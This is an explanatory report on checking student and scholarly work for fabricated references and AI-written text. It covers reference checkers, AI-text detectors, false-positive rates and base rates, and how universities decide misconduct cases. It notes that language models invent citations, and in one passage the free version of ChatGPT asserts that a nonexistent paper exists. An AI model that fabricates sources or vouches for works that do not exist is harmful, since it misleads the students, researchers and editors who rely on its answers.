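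The tool then looks for the work, starting with the search that requires the fewest resources. It searches its own store of verified references, follows any link or DOI, queries eight scholarly sources and finally searches the web, stopping once it has enough evidence that the reference is real. It compares the reference with each record field by field, ignoring harmless differences such as capitalization and known abbreviations. It uses a language model to decide cases that fixed rules cannot settle.

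Many checkers return only "real" or "fake". CiteTracer has a third verdict for references that a person should look at, such as one that cites a blog post, one with a page range that no database records, or one that lists an author as Kate when the record has Katherine. Li and colleagues also want a person to check every reference that the tool labels fabricated before an editor acts on it.

Most checkers have to decide how similar two titles must be to count as the same. A common measure is

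similarity = 1 − d / L,

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other and L is the length of the longer title. Sakai and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.9. One paper in their audit cited "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", a real article whose title should continue "language generation tasks". The full title has 86 characters and the shortened one lacks 26, so the similarity is 1 − 26/86, or about 0.70, and the software could not match it. The truncated title also appeared in Semantic Scholar, so the author may simply have copied it from there. A lower threshold would have accepted this reference, but it would also have accepted more fabricated titles that resemble real ones.

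A general chatbot with suitable instructions can do some of the same work. In a pilot, Ali and Elawady planted ten nonexistent works and ten real works with corrupted details among 80 genuine references from student dissertations. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten nonexistent works. Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine and missed one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. Claude also caught several of the corrupted references. Ali and Elawady do not report how many of the genuine references the chatbots flagged, so it is unclear how much manual checking a teacher would still have to do.

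Plagiarism software can also help check references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, uses iThenticate to compare submitted references with published bibliographies. Genuine references often closely match entries in other reference lists, so she manually checks those with unusual or partial matches.

### How often the software is wrong

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* compares five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. The 33 faulty references included some with wrong authors or DOIs and some to works that could not be verified.

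| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Genuine references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

The percentages are rough, because 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. The comparison also puts some of the tools at a disadvantage, because HalRef is designed for the page layout of one family of conferences, and HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases, which mainly cover computer science and related fields.

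Even a tool with so many false flags can be better than random sampling. If RefChecker's rates held for a list of 50 entries with two fabrications, it would flag about 26, including both fabrications about 94% of the time. Someone who checked 25 entries at random would find both only 24% of the time. The flags are useful for deciding what to check by hand, but at these rates a flag alone is not enough for a finding against an author.

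A much larger screening took place at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, where the software company GPTZero began with 300 of about 20,000 submissions. According to Naddaf and Quill, it eventually screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for manual checking. ICLR (2026) reports that the senior reviewers responsible for each paper checked the flags first, and that the program chairs, who run the conference, then rechecked every flagged reference. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and let authors appeal.

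ICLR says the system had a significant false positive rate. False positives were rare as a share of all genuine references, because the tool flagged only about 1.3% of the citations it screened. But most flags can still be wrong, because genuine references vastly outnumber fabricated ones. Li and colleagues collected 807 fabricated citations from 647 submissions that the chairs had rejected for containing them. If that collection is complete, the chairs rejected roughly two thirds of the flagged manuscripts but confirmed fewer than one in ten flagged citations as fabricated. The true share of flagged citations that were fabricated may be higher, since one confirmed fabrication was enough to reject a paper and the chairs may not have recorded any others.

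GPTZero did far worse when Li and colleagues tested it against CiteTracer. It flagged 372 of 1,001 genuine references (37%), while CiteTracer called 69 of 1,015 fabricated (7%). The ICLR figures rule out a 37% rate for ordinary reference lists under the conference's settings. About two thirds of the genuine references in the test had deliberate but harmless changes, such as abbreviated conference names or shortened author lists, and GPTZero seems to have treated many of these as errors. CiteTracer also recognised 796 of the 807 ICLR fabrications and marked the other 11 as uncertain, but the conference's own screening had already found all 807, so this result doesn't show how well CiteTracer detects fabrications that the screening missed.

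*Nature*'s own audit started with more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The company Grounded AI ran its reference checker on them and ranked them by the number of serious faults in their references and how much those faults resembled AI errors. Reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65, found that the suspect references in 22 were genuine, and could not settle the other 13. The tool was therefore right about 65% to 78% of the publications it ranked as worst.

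From the 65 confirmed cases, Naddaf and Quill estimate that more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 contain an invalid reference. That is probably too low, because they did not check a few hundred other publications that the tool had marked as risky. But they would probably have confirmed invalid references in a smaller share of the publications further down the ranking. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabrication in all ten papers with nine or more flagged entries, in 17 of the 28 with four, and in only 123 of the 2,256 with one.

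Audits that skip checking by hand can greatly overstate the number of fabricated references. In *The 17% Gap* (January 2026), İlter ran 5,514 citations from 50 survey papers on AI through an automatic pipeline and labelled 939 of them (17%) "phantoms". By İlter's own breakdown, 737 of these were probably real papers whose references the software had garbled when it read the PDF. Another 154 had dead DOIs, at least 33 of which look like real DOIs that the software had cut short. Only 48, under 1% of the 5,514 citations, resembled nothing in the databases, and İlter did not check by hand whether those works existed.

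İlter argues that 17% is likely a lower bound, since some of the other 1,780 citations that the pipeline could not resolve may also be invalid. The breakdown suggests instead that the true rate is below 17%. The phantom rate was also flat from September 2024 to January 2026, which İlter interprets as a stable level of decay. But one would also expect a flat rate from a measure that mostly counts PDF errors, and Sakai and colleagues, who confirmed cases by hand, found 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025.

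Denny and colleagues selected 464 candidates from 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021, then searched for each candidate by hand. They confirmed 30 fabrications, about 6% of the candidates, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Their count includes 17 references that attached false details to a real title, as well as 13 with no corresponding publication. They counted a reference only if they could show that it contained false information, so they may have missed some.

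### Genuine references that get flagged

Translated titles are a common cause of false flags. ICLR's system flagged references that gave a foreign title in English, because the databases listed the work only under its original title. Several of *Nature*'s 13 unsettled publications cited articles in regional journals in other languages, which are hard to find even by hand. Print-only works, blog posts, technical reports and software pages may not be in scholarly databases. Zhao and colleagues found that nonacademic sources and misread titles were the main reasons genuine references went unmatched.

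The databases also contain errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the largest group, the reference was correct in the printed paper but wrong in the publisher's data, which listed one author, Chesñevar, as "Ches nevar". Another 188 were acceptable variants of the correct reference. Springer Nature's research integrity director, Chris Graf, told Retraction Watch that authors write references in many ways and often leave out the DOI, so simple tools produce false positives.

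These errors affect some authors more than others. A historian who cites local studies in Turkish or Polish is likely to get more queries than a computer scientist whose sources all have DOIs, even if both reference lists are perfect. An editor can reduce the unfairness by asking for a scan of the title page or a library record before drawing a conclusion.

### Fabricated works in the databases

Fabricated references can also pass a check, because some of them have entries in the databases. The librarian Aaron Tay explains how this happens in Google Scholar in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. When Google Scholar cannot match a cited work to a document, it may create a record from the citation alone and mark it "CITATION". This is useful for real works that are not online, but it can also create records for works that do not exist. Tay found one such record with 43 citations.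 Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, so people may have introduced the error before ChatGPT existed, although Tay doubts that all of the dates are right.

When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about this work, it said the paper existed and pointed to a journal page that cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference, but its answers varied with the wording of the question. Sakai and colleagues found a similar case. A supposed 2024 conference paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" appears in Google Scholar, and at least two papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues' audit accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so the audit could have accepted works like these.

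OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create records from citations alone, so Tay considers them safer for checking references. They can still link a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title, which makes the reference look valid. A checker that stores the references it has verified, as CiteTracer does, could also keep accepting a fabricated reference after wrongly accepting it once.

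Probably only a small share of fabricated references would pass a lookup so far. Topaz's group found that models rarely invent the same reference twice, and Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates a record only after several papers have cited a work. The exceptions are references that one author copies from another, which look respectable because they already have citations. Anyone checking a reference should accept only the work itself, or the journal's own page for it, as proof that it exists, no matter how many other papers cite it.

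## Interpreting the score of an AI-text detector

When a reference checker flags a citation, a reader can look for the cited work, but an AI-text detector's score gives the reader nothing to check. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), in which a working group at the Canadian university recommends against detectors, contrasts them with plagiarism software, which identifies a document that teacher and student can both read. A detector's score also doesn't show whether the sources exist or the claims are true.

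### How detectors work

Many detectors measure how predictable the wording is. They run the text through a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities in one number:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N),

where N is the number of words and p₁ to p_N are their probabilities. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies across the text. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero's detector relies on both measures.

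Other detectors learn the difference from examples. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes two ways to train them. Developers can train a classifier on measurements of each essay, such as perplexity or features of style, or train a neural network directly on the text of human and AI essays. The neural networks are usually slightly more accurate on essays like those in their training data, but their results are hard to explain, and their accuracy may drop sharply on a new kind of assignment or on text from a new model. Pangram, a commercial detector, is a neural network that does not use perplexity. Its developers say they reduce false positives by repeatedly retraining it on human texts that are hard for it to classify.

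Asking an ordinary chatbot whether AI wrote an essay is a poor substitute for a detector, and Hao calls it highly unreliable. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested a general model, GPT-5 Nano, alongside detectors. It flagged as AI-written 46.7% of a set of research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, years before chatbots could have written them.

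AI companies could make detection easier by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that special software can recognise. Finding a watermark would be good evidence that a particular company's model wrote the text, but its absence would prove little, since the student could have used a model without one.

### What the percentage means

Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, added an AI-text detector in April 2023. Turnitin's *What is AI writing detection?*, an early description of the tool, explains that the software divides a submission into segments, scores each sentence from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and uses the segments' average scores to estimate the percentage of the text that AI wrote. A score of 40% therefore means that the software estimates AI wrote 40% of the text, not that there is a 40% chance the student used AI.

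The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* says that the tool flags a sentence only if it reaches a confidence threshold of 98%. According to the advice, a score of 40% means the tool is 98% confident that AI wrote 40% of the text. The threshold is a setting inside the software, not the share of flagged students who used AI, though a student could easily read it that way. That share also depends on how many students used AI overall, which the software cannot determine. Melbourne says it is seeking more detail on how Turnitin calculates its confidence.

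Other tools report results differently. GPTZero, as Isley and colleagues explain, estimates the probability that a text is human, AI-written or a mixture, then gives the most probable label with a confidence level. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, calculated the cut-off that best separated human from AI texts for several detectors that score texts from 0 to 1. For Pangram, the best cut-off was about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. Most of its scores were so close to 0 or 1 that many other cut-offs would have worked almost as well. Still, a raw score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of AI authorship, and it may mean something different in another tool.

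Low scores need particular caution. Mount Royal University reports that Turnitin now shows an asterisk instead of a number for results below 20%, because false positives are more common in that range.

### The early record

The best-known evidence against detectors is a spring 2023 paper by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. It tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

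Those 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which suggested that the detectors were responding to simple and predictable wording. To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT replace words in the TOEFL essays with ones a native speaker might choose, and the average flag rate fell sharply to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the wording of the American essays, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

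The comparison between the two groups is imperfect because they differed in task, and probably in age, as well as in language. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, which was already an old model. But the rewording experiment compared the same essays before and after rewording, so it is good evidence that plain vocabulary caused many of the false flags.

Turnitin's own figure from that spring was far lower, a false positive rate of under 1% for whole documents, counting only documents in which the tool reported at least 20% AI writing. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that the company checked its detector on 800,000 academic texts written before ChatGPT's release.

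Turnitin also gave a false positive rate of about 4% for sentences. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, explains this as the chance that a highlighted sentence was written by a human. A false positive rate is usually the share of human sentences that a tool flags, which could be much higher or lower than 4% here. In 54% of cases, the wrongly highlighted sentence was next to AI writing, so a teacher who relies on the highlighting to identify individual AI sentences will sometimes choose the wrong ones.

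Turnitin's test was very large, but outsiders could not repeat it. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that the company declined to make its detector available for testing. Mount Royal University cites two independent comparisons from 2023. In one, none of 14 detectors reached 80% overall accuracy. In the other, 16 detectors wrongly flagged between zero and 31% of human essays as AI-written, and Turnitin did better than most. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy.

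Even a false-positive rate of 1% worried universities with many students. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) calculated that a detector with this rate could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted to Turnitin in 2022. Washington State University's *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026) made a similar calculation for fall 2024, when the university used Turnitin to analyse 148,547 assessments, 1% of which is about 1,485.

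Both numbers are projections. Turnitin had no AI detector in 2022, and nobody at Washington State counted 1,485 wrongly flagged assessments. The Washington State figure also treats every assessment as human-written, but only those that really were could be false positives. The true false positive rate could also have been above 1%, and Davis mentions studies that found higher rates.

### Tests of newer detectors

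Jabarian and Imas ran one of the larger independent tests of recent commercial detectors. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, product and restaurant reviews, novels and résumés, and had four language models write matching passages. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.8% of the human passages in any genre, Originality.ai 2.2% and GPTZero 2.4%. All three caught at least 93% of the AI passages from every model in every genre. An open-source classifier trained on GPT-2's output wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. The researchers set each tool's cut-off on the same texts they tested it on, so these rates are probably slightly better than a user would get.

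Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on 495 passages that 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists wrote before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, and 16 of those were fiction. Each detector missed at most two of 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from simple prompts. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that Originality.ai flags more human text than its competitors, and ranked Pangram first among seven detectors.

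Isley and colleagues provide the evidence closest to student writing. They ran GPTZero and Pangram on thousands of application essays submitted to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2022. GPTZero labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of each year's essays as AI-written with high confidence, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1% as AI-written. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so a few of that year's flags could be correct, though this is unlikely.

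Two other tests found no false positives. Karr and colleagues ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts from a public benchmark, which the detectors' developers may also have used.

| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
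| Isley and colleagues | Application essays, 2020–2022 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by established writers | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 benchmark texts | 0% | 0% | not tested |

If a detector flags none of n independent texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1% for 306 texts and 1.5% for 200. For unassisted human writing of a few hundred words or more, these results still mostly support the false positive rates below 1% that Pangram and GPTZero advertise. The 61% from 2023 is no longer a reasonable estimate for these two products, though it may still be a fair warning about a free detector built on an old model.

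None of these five tests used coursework or included Turnitin, the detector that most of the universities discussed here have had to decide about. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* mentions a study of 160 genuine student assignments that produced no false positives, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a false positive rate of nearly 2%. A university that relies on Turnitin therefore has less independent evidence about it than about two of its competitors.

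### Mixed and short texts

The tests above mostly compare text that a person wrote alone with text that a model wrote alone. Many students mix the two, for example by writing a draft and asking a chatbot to improve it. Hao writes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify text of mixed origin.

Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite the old abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten versions and GPTZero flagged 38%, although neither had flagged any of the originals. The researchers describe this as light editing of the kind that many university guidelines allow, and conclude that honest students are at risk. But their instructions did not limit the model to correcting grammar, so some of the edits may have gone well beyond what a university would permit. The detectors also correctly identified text that a model had reworded. Whether a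 flag is a false positive depends on what the assignment allowed, and the score cannot show whether the student or the model supplied the ideas.

Similar problems arise with other tools and languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai flagged 88% of human-written Arabic articles after Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished them. Adelphi University's *Guidance for faculty in reporting suspected GenAI misuse* (2025) warns that Turnitin's detector registers heavy use of the writing assistant Grammarly as AI. Mount Royal University says that most students cannot easily tell where Grammarly's grammar checking ends and its text generation begins.

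Some detectors have a separate "mixed" label. It may correctly describe many students' work, but a teacher should treat it as much weaker evidence than the "AI" label. When Isley and colleagues counted mixed labels as flags, Pangram's false positive rate on the old application essays rose from at most 0.1% to between 1.4% and 2.8%.

Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero classed 108 of the first group as human, but only 10 of the second as AI or mixed. Two of the paper's authors also wrote Pangram's technical report. Nobody knew whether a person or an AI had written each article, so the comparison cannot show which tool was right. A teacher who tries several detectors until one gives a high score will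 wrongly flag more students than any single tool would.

Short texts give a detector less to analyze. Turnitin raised its minimum length from 150 to 300 words in 2023 because of concerns about false positives. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram remained fairly accurate on passages of under 50 words, but that GPTZero and Originality.ai were not suitable for them. A flag on a short exam answer or discussion post is therefore weaker evidence than a flag on an essay, and Turnitin will not score most such answers and posts.

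### Whether errors fall on particular groups

Many university statements cite Liang's result as if it applied to current detectors. Isley and colleagues looked for the same bias in the application essays and found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. With so few false positives, they could have missed a small difference, but not one as large as Liang found in 2023. Their applicants wanted to enter a competitive master's programme and probably wrote better English than many first-year students. The bias may still exist for weaker writers or in other tools.

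Even a detector without this bias can flag international students more often, because they may use AI more. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants, compared with 38.6% of domestic ones. The programme banned AI, so flagging these essays fit its rules. In a course that allows AI help with language but bans AI-written essays, the same detector would make teachers more suspicious of students who write in a second language, even though the help they used was permitted.

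Evidence of bias between fields is weaker. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but only 2.1% of chemistry abstracts. They conclude that detectors behave unevenly across fields, but a likelier explanation is that the theologians used AI more, since Pangram flagged no abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in either field. The researchers note that the recent flags are not confirmed false positives. Scores rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, but that analysis combined original abstracts with AI rewrites, so it does not show that detectors flag human authors for writing in an academic style.

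Mount Royal University expects detectors to harm neurodivergent students as well, because some of these students write in a formal, regular style. That follows from how perplexity works, and Davis cites studies that found higher error rates for this group. None of the recent tests in the table measured error rates for neurodivergent students.

### How many flags are wrong

As with reference checkers, the share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on the base rate, which here is the share of scripts that AI wrote.

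Suppose a university runs 10,000 scripts through a detector that catches 80% of AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If AI wrote 12% of the scripts, the detector catches 960 of the 1,200 AI scripts and wrongly flags 88 of the 8,800 human ones. About 8% of the flags are wrong. If AI wrote only 1% of the scripts, the same detector catches 80 and wrongly flags 99, so 55% of the flags are wrong.

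| Scripts written by AI | False positive rate | AI scripts caught | Human scripts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1% | 960 | 88 | 8% |
| 12% | 5% | 960 | 440 | 31% |
| 1% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 11% |

The last row uses a false positive rate close to the one Isley and colleagues measured on application essays. At that rate, a flag is fairly strong evidence even when few students cheat. The 80% detection rate is an assumption, and the real rate can be much lower when AI text is rewritten to disguise it.

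The 12% is the share of British undergraduates who put AI-generated text straight into assessed work, according to a 2026 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. The share was 3% in 2024. Do, who runs an educational technology company, cites the survey in a guest post for the institute. The share of scripts that contain pasted AI text could be lower than the share of students who paste it. If each of these students did it in one script out of six, only 2% of scripts would contain pasted AI text. The detector in the first example would then catch 160 scripts and wrongly flag 98, so 38% of its flags would be wrong. Some of the students may also have pasted only a paragraph, which a detector is less likely to catch.

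Turnitin (2026) reports that since October 2025 its detector has found more than 80% AI writing in about 15% of essay submissions, compared with an average of 3% when the tool came out in April 2023. This suggests that the base rate of AI-written essays is now high in many places. But the figure includes the detector's false positives and leaves out the AI-written essays it missed, and it comes from the company that sells the tool. An average over all Turnitin's customers is also a poor guide to a particular course, since supervised and take-home essays from the same students could have very different base rates.

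Teachers can apply the same reasoning to a single student. The odds that AI wrote a flagged script are

odds before the flag × detection rate / false positive rate.

If a detector flags 80% of AI-written texts and 1% of human-written ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 80. The multiplier drops to 16 if the detector flags 5% of human-written texts. A teacher with good reason to suspect the student can start with higher odds, but only if that reason is independent of the score. Suspicion based on smooth, formulaic prose is not independent, because the same wording may have raised the score. Mount Royal University cites a warning that a teacher who has seen a high score is more likely to interpret ordinary academic prose as a sign of AI.

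A student's chance of being falsely flagged at least once also rises with each script submitted. In the application data, each person submitted at least five essays. Pangram wrongly labelled 2.8% of the 2022 essays "AI" or "mixed", but 11.9% of applicants had at least one essay wrongly labelled, close to the 13% expected if the errors on five essays were independent. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of scripts and its errors are independent, a student who submits 40 scripts written without AI over a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 4%.

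### What universities have decided

Several universities have dropped Turnitin's detector because of its errors. Vanderbilt did so in August 2023, four months after the detector's launch. It cited the projected 750 false flags and objected that Turnitin had switched the feature on with less than a day's notice and had not explained in detail how it worked. Oregon State University's *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* also cites false positives as a reason for switching the detector off that September. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) reports that the tool more than once classed human text as 100% AI in internal tests, and also mentions the tool's cost and research on bias.

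Washington State cancelled its contract in February 2026. Davis cites the projected 1,485 false flags, growing distress among students, and scores that only instructors could see. Davis also reports that 33% of the university's hearing-board cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of not responsible because the instructor had submitted a detector result without other evidence. The board found only that a score was not enough evidence, so some of these students may still have used AI improperly.

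Some of the teaching staff objected. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the faculty senate's forum, points out that the university already banned using a score as the only evidence. Some instructors had used the detector to decide which submissions to compare with a student's earlier writing, and they expected the cancellation to increase their workload.

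This is a good argument where AI use is common and the detector is accurate. In the first row of the table, an instructor would look more closely at 1,048 scripts instead of 10,000, and would be right to suspect more than nine in ten of them. The argument is weaker where AI use is rare. It also depends on instructors following the rule, and the hearing-board cases show that some did not. In its response, the senate accepted that staff rarely rely on the detector alone and needed more notice, but reported that the university still considered the software problematic.

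Other universities dropped Turnitin's AI detector for reasons that would still apply if it were more accurate. The University of New England in Australia switched it off in February 2026 because its new assessment rules allow unrestricted AI use in learning tasks and require controlled conditions for assessments that must be secure. Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) cites trust and clarity as reasons for its decision, and recommends that students use Grammarly, which can trigger the detector at universities that still use it. Arcadia University let its contract lapse in June 2026 because new terms would have given Turnitin a permanent licence to use student papers to develop its products, including AI.

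Nine South African universities described their policies to Mashabane for *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026). Some had dropped detectors, one had never adopted them, and many said that a detector's result could not be conclusive evidence of misconduct.

Universities that keep Turnitin's detector limit what staff can do with a score. Austin Peay State University's *Generative AI Resources* tells staff to treat the score as one part of a review that includes a conversation with the student. At the University of Melbourne, a high score is a reason to investigate further but would not normally be the only evidence for an allegation. Staff may ask students to explain how they developed their argument and chose their sources, or to provide notes and early drafts.

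## Deciding a student's case

A marker who decides to act on a suspicion must first choose what to accuse the student of, because the charge determines what the university must prove. The marker can usually find out whether a cited work exists by searching for it, but the finished essay rarely contains proof that a language model wrote it.

### The burden and standard of proof

Students in England and Wales who have lost an appeal at their university can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA's *Casework note* on AI says that the burden of proof is on the university, not the student. The usual standard is the balance of probabilities, so the panel must think misconduct more likely than not.

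A detector's score alone can seem to meet this standard. In the earlier example, where AI wrote 2% of the scripts, a flagged script had a 62% chance of being AI-written, which is more likely than not. But a panel that upheld every flag would punish an innocent student in 38% of its cases.

The University of Adelaide, in *Beyond the gut feeling* (2025), tells staff that neither a Turnitin score nor a "feeling" about the style is sufficient evidence. The University of Melbourne has a similar rule, but interviews by Farrago, a student magazine there, suggest that staff often don't clearly distinguish a detector's flag from evidence.

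### Accusations about references

In July 2025 the OIA published *AI and academic misconduct*, which summarises six complaints about AI. In one, Turnitin had given a postgraduate's essay a high AI score, and the essay cited some works that did not exist. The student denied using AI, blamed mistakes in recording a large number of sources, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university treated the fabricated references as a strong sign of AI and failed the student on the module. The OIA objected that the university had not explained why the student's evidence was unconvincing, but it did not decide whether the university's inference from the references was sound. The university agreed to reconsider the case from the start.

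A panel can test the student's explanation that poor record-keeping caused the errors. A badly recorded reference may have the wrong year or a garbled title, but it should still lead to a real work that supports the sentence citing it. If the "correct" source has a different title and authors and is about something else, poor record-keeping is an unlikely explanation. The panel also needs to look up the replacement sources.

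A teacher who has proved that a reference is fabricated still doesn't know how it got into the essay. The student may have trusted a chatbot, copied the entry from somebody else's bibliography, or made up a source to reach a required number. Making up a source is dishonest, while trusting a chatbot is careless and may not even break the rules of a course that allows AI for literature searches.

A university can often act without settling whether a student acted intentionally or out of ignorance. Nowak (2026), in *The procedures of investigating academic misconduct*, notes that the University of York counts fabricating evidence as misconduct and does not explicitly distinguish between the two. London Metropolitan University's *Academic Misconduct Policy and Procedure* provides for guidance on "poor academic practice" when work falls below the threshold for minor misconduct. A marker can also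 take off marks for a source that does not exist, as for any other serious error of scholarship.

Treating the reference as poor scholarship avoids an argument about AI that the university might lose. But a student who deliberately invented half a bibliography may then get the same mild penalty as one who failed to check a chatbot's suggestions.

### Talking to the student

The OIA expects a university to tell the student in writing which rule they may have broken and why it thinks so, and to share all the evidence, including the detector's report, before any meeting. School teachers often handle suspicions themselves, with much less procedure. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* cites a national poll in which more than 40% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used a detector in the previous school year.

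NPR interviewed Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland whose teacher sent her a screenshot of a detector's result, a 30.76% probability that she had used AI in a piece about music. Even if taken at face value, that figure means she probably hadn't. Ostovitz denied using AI and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher did not reply and lowered her grade. When Ostovitz's mother later met with the teacher, the teacher said they had never seen the message, and after the meeting they no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI.

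John Grady, who teaches in Ohio, runs every essay through GPTZero. If the score is above 50%, he looks at how long the student spent writing and how much they revised. If there was little of either, he asks the student to explain. Students who admit using AI rewrite the essay for less credit. He estimates that about 75% of those who used AI admit it, but this estimate is rough because he cannot be sure which of the students who deny it are telling the truth.

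A student's admission is usually the best evidence of AI use that a university can get. In one OIA case, a student told examiners that AI had helped to write a dissertation, but had not declared this on the submission form. The university didn't need a detector to justify a mark of zero, and the OIA did not uphold the student's complaint.

But examiners can misremember or misinterpret an admission. In another case, a panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the transcript and found that the student had only mentioned using Google to look up synonyms. It told the university to reconsider the AI charge, though it accepted a separate finding that another person had given the student too much help.

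Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) examines the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities and finds that they rely increasingly on declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. One danger is that an innocent student will confess, which can be the sensible choice if an admission means a quick rewrite and a denial means months of investigation.

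### Drafts and version history

Many word processors record when text appeared in a document and how it changed. A history of gradual writing and revision over several days supports a student's claim to have written the text. A long passage that appeared all at once needs explaining, but the student may have written it in another program and pasted it in. A gradual history does not prove that the student composed the text, since anyone can type out a chatbot's answer. Notes and early drafts have the same weakness, because a chatbot can produce those too.

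Drafts can still make a large difference to a case. Take a flagged script with the same 62% chance of being AI-written, and suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of honest students can produce a convincing draft but only 20% of those who used AI can. A convincing draft lowers the chance to 29%, and failure to produce one raises it to 87%. Counting that failure against a student is fair only if students knew in advance that they should keep their drafts.

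According to The Daily Campus' *How much cheating and AI misuse goes on at UConn Storrs?*, drafts helped to clear two University of Connecticut students in May 2025. Both had submitted history papers noticeably more sophisticated than their earlier work. The hearing panels pointed out that the students had handwritten the earlier samples in class but had written the papers over a longer period. Each student also produced a draft that resembled both the earlier work and the final paper, so the panels could see how one might have developed into the other.

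A university judged an autistic student's essay to be partly AI-written. The student supplied planning notes and other evidence of preparation. The panel compared the essay with the student's other work but did not show the student all the pieces it used. The OIA upheld the complaint, partly because the panel had not properly considered the notes, and the university then cleared the student.

No5 (2026), a barristers' chambers, describes a client whose marks had risen sharply after ADHD treatment and much extra work. The student had declared using AI to plan the essay and check its grammar, and had drafts and a record of that use. The university still found the student guilty of undeclared AI use and made them repeat the year. The student lost a first appeal and won a second with legal help. This account comes from the student's own lawyer, but it shows why improvement alone is poor evidence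 of cheating.

### Vivas

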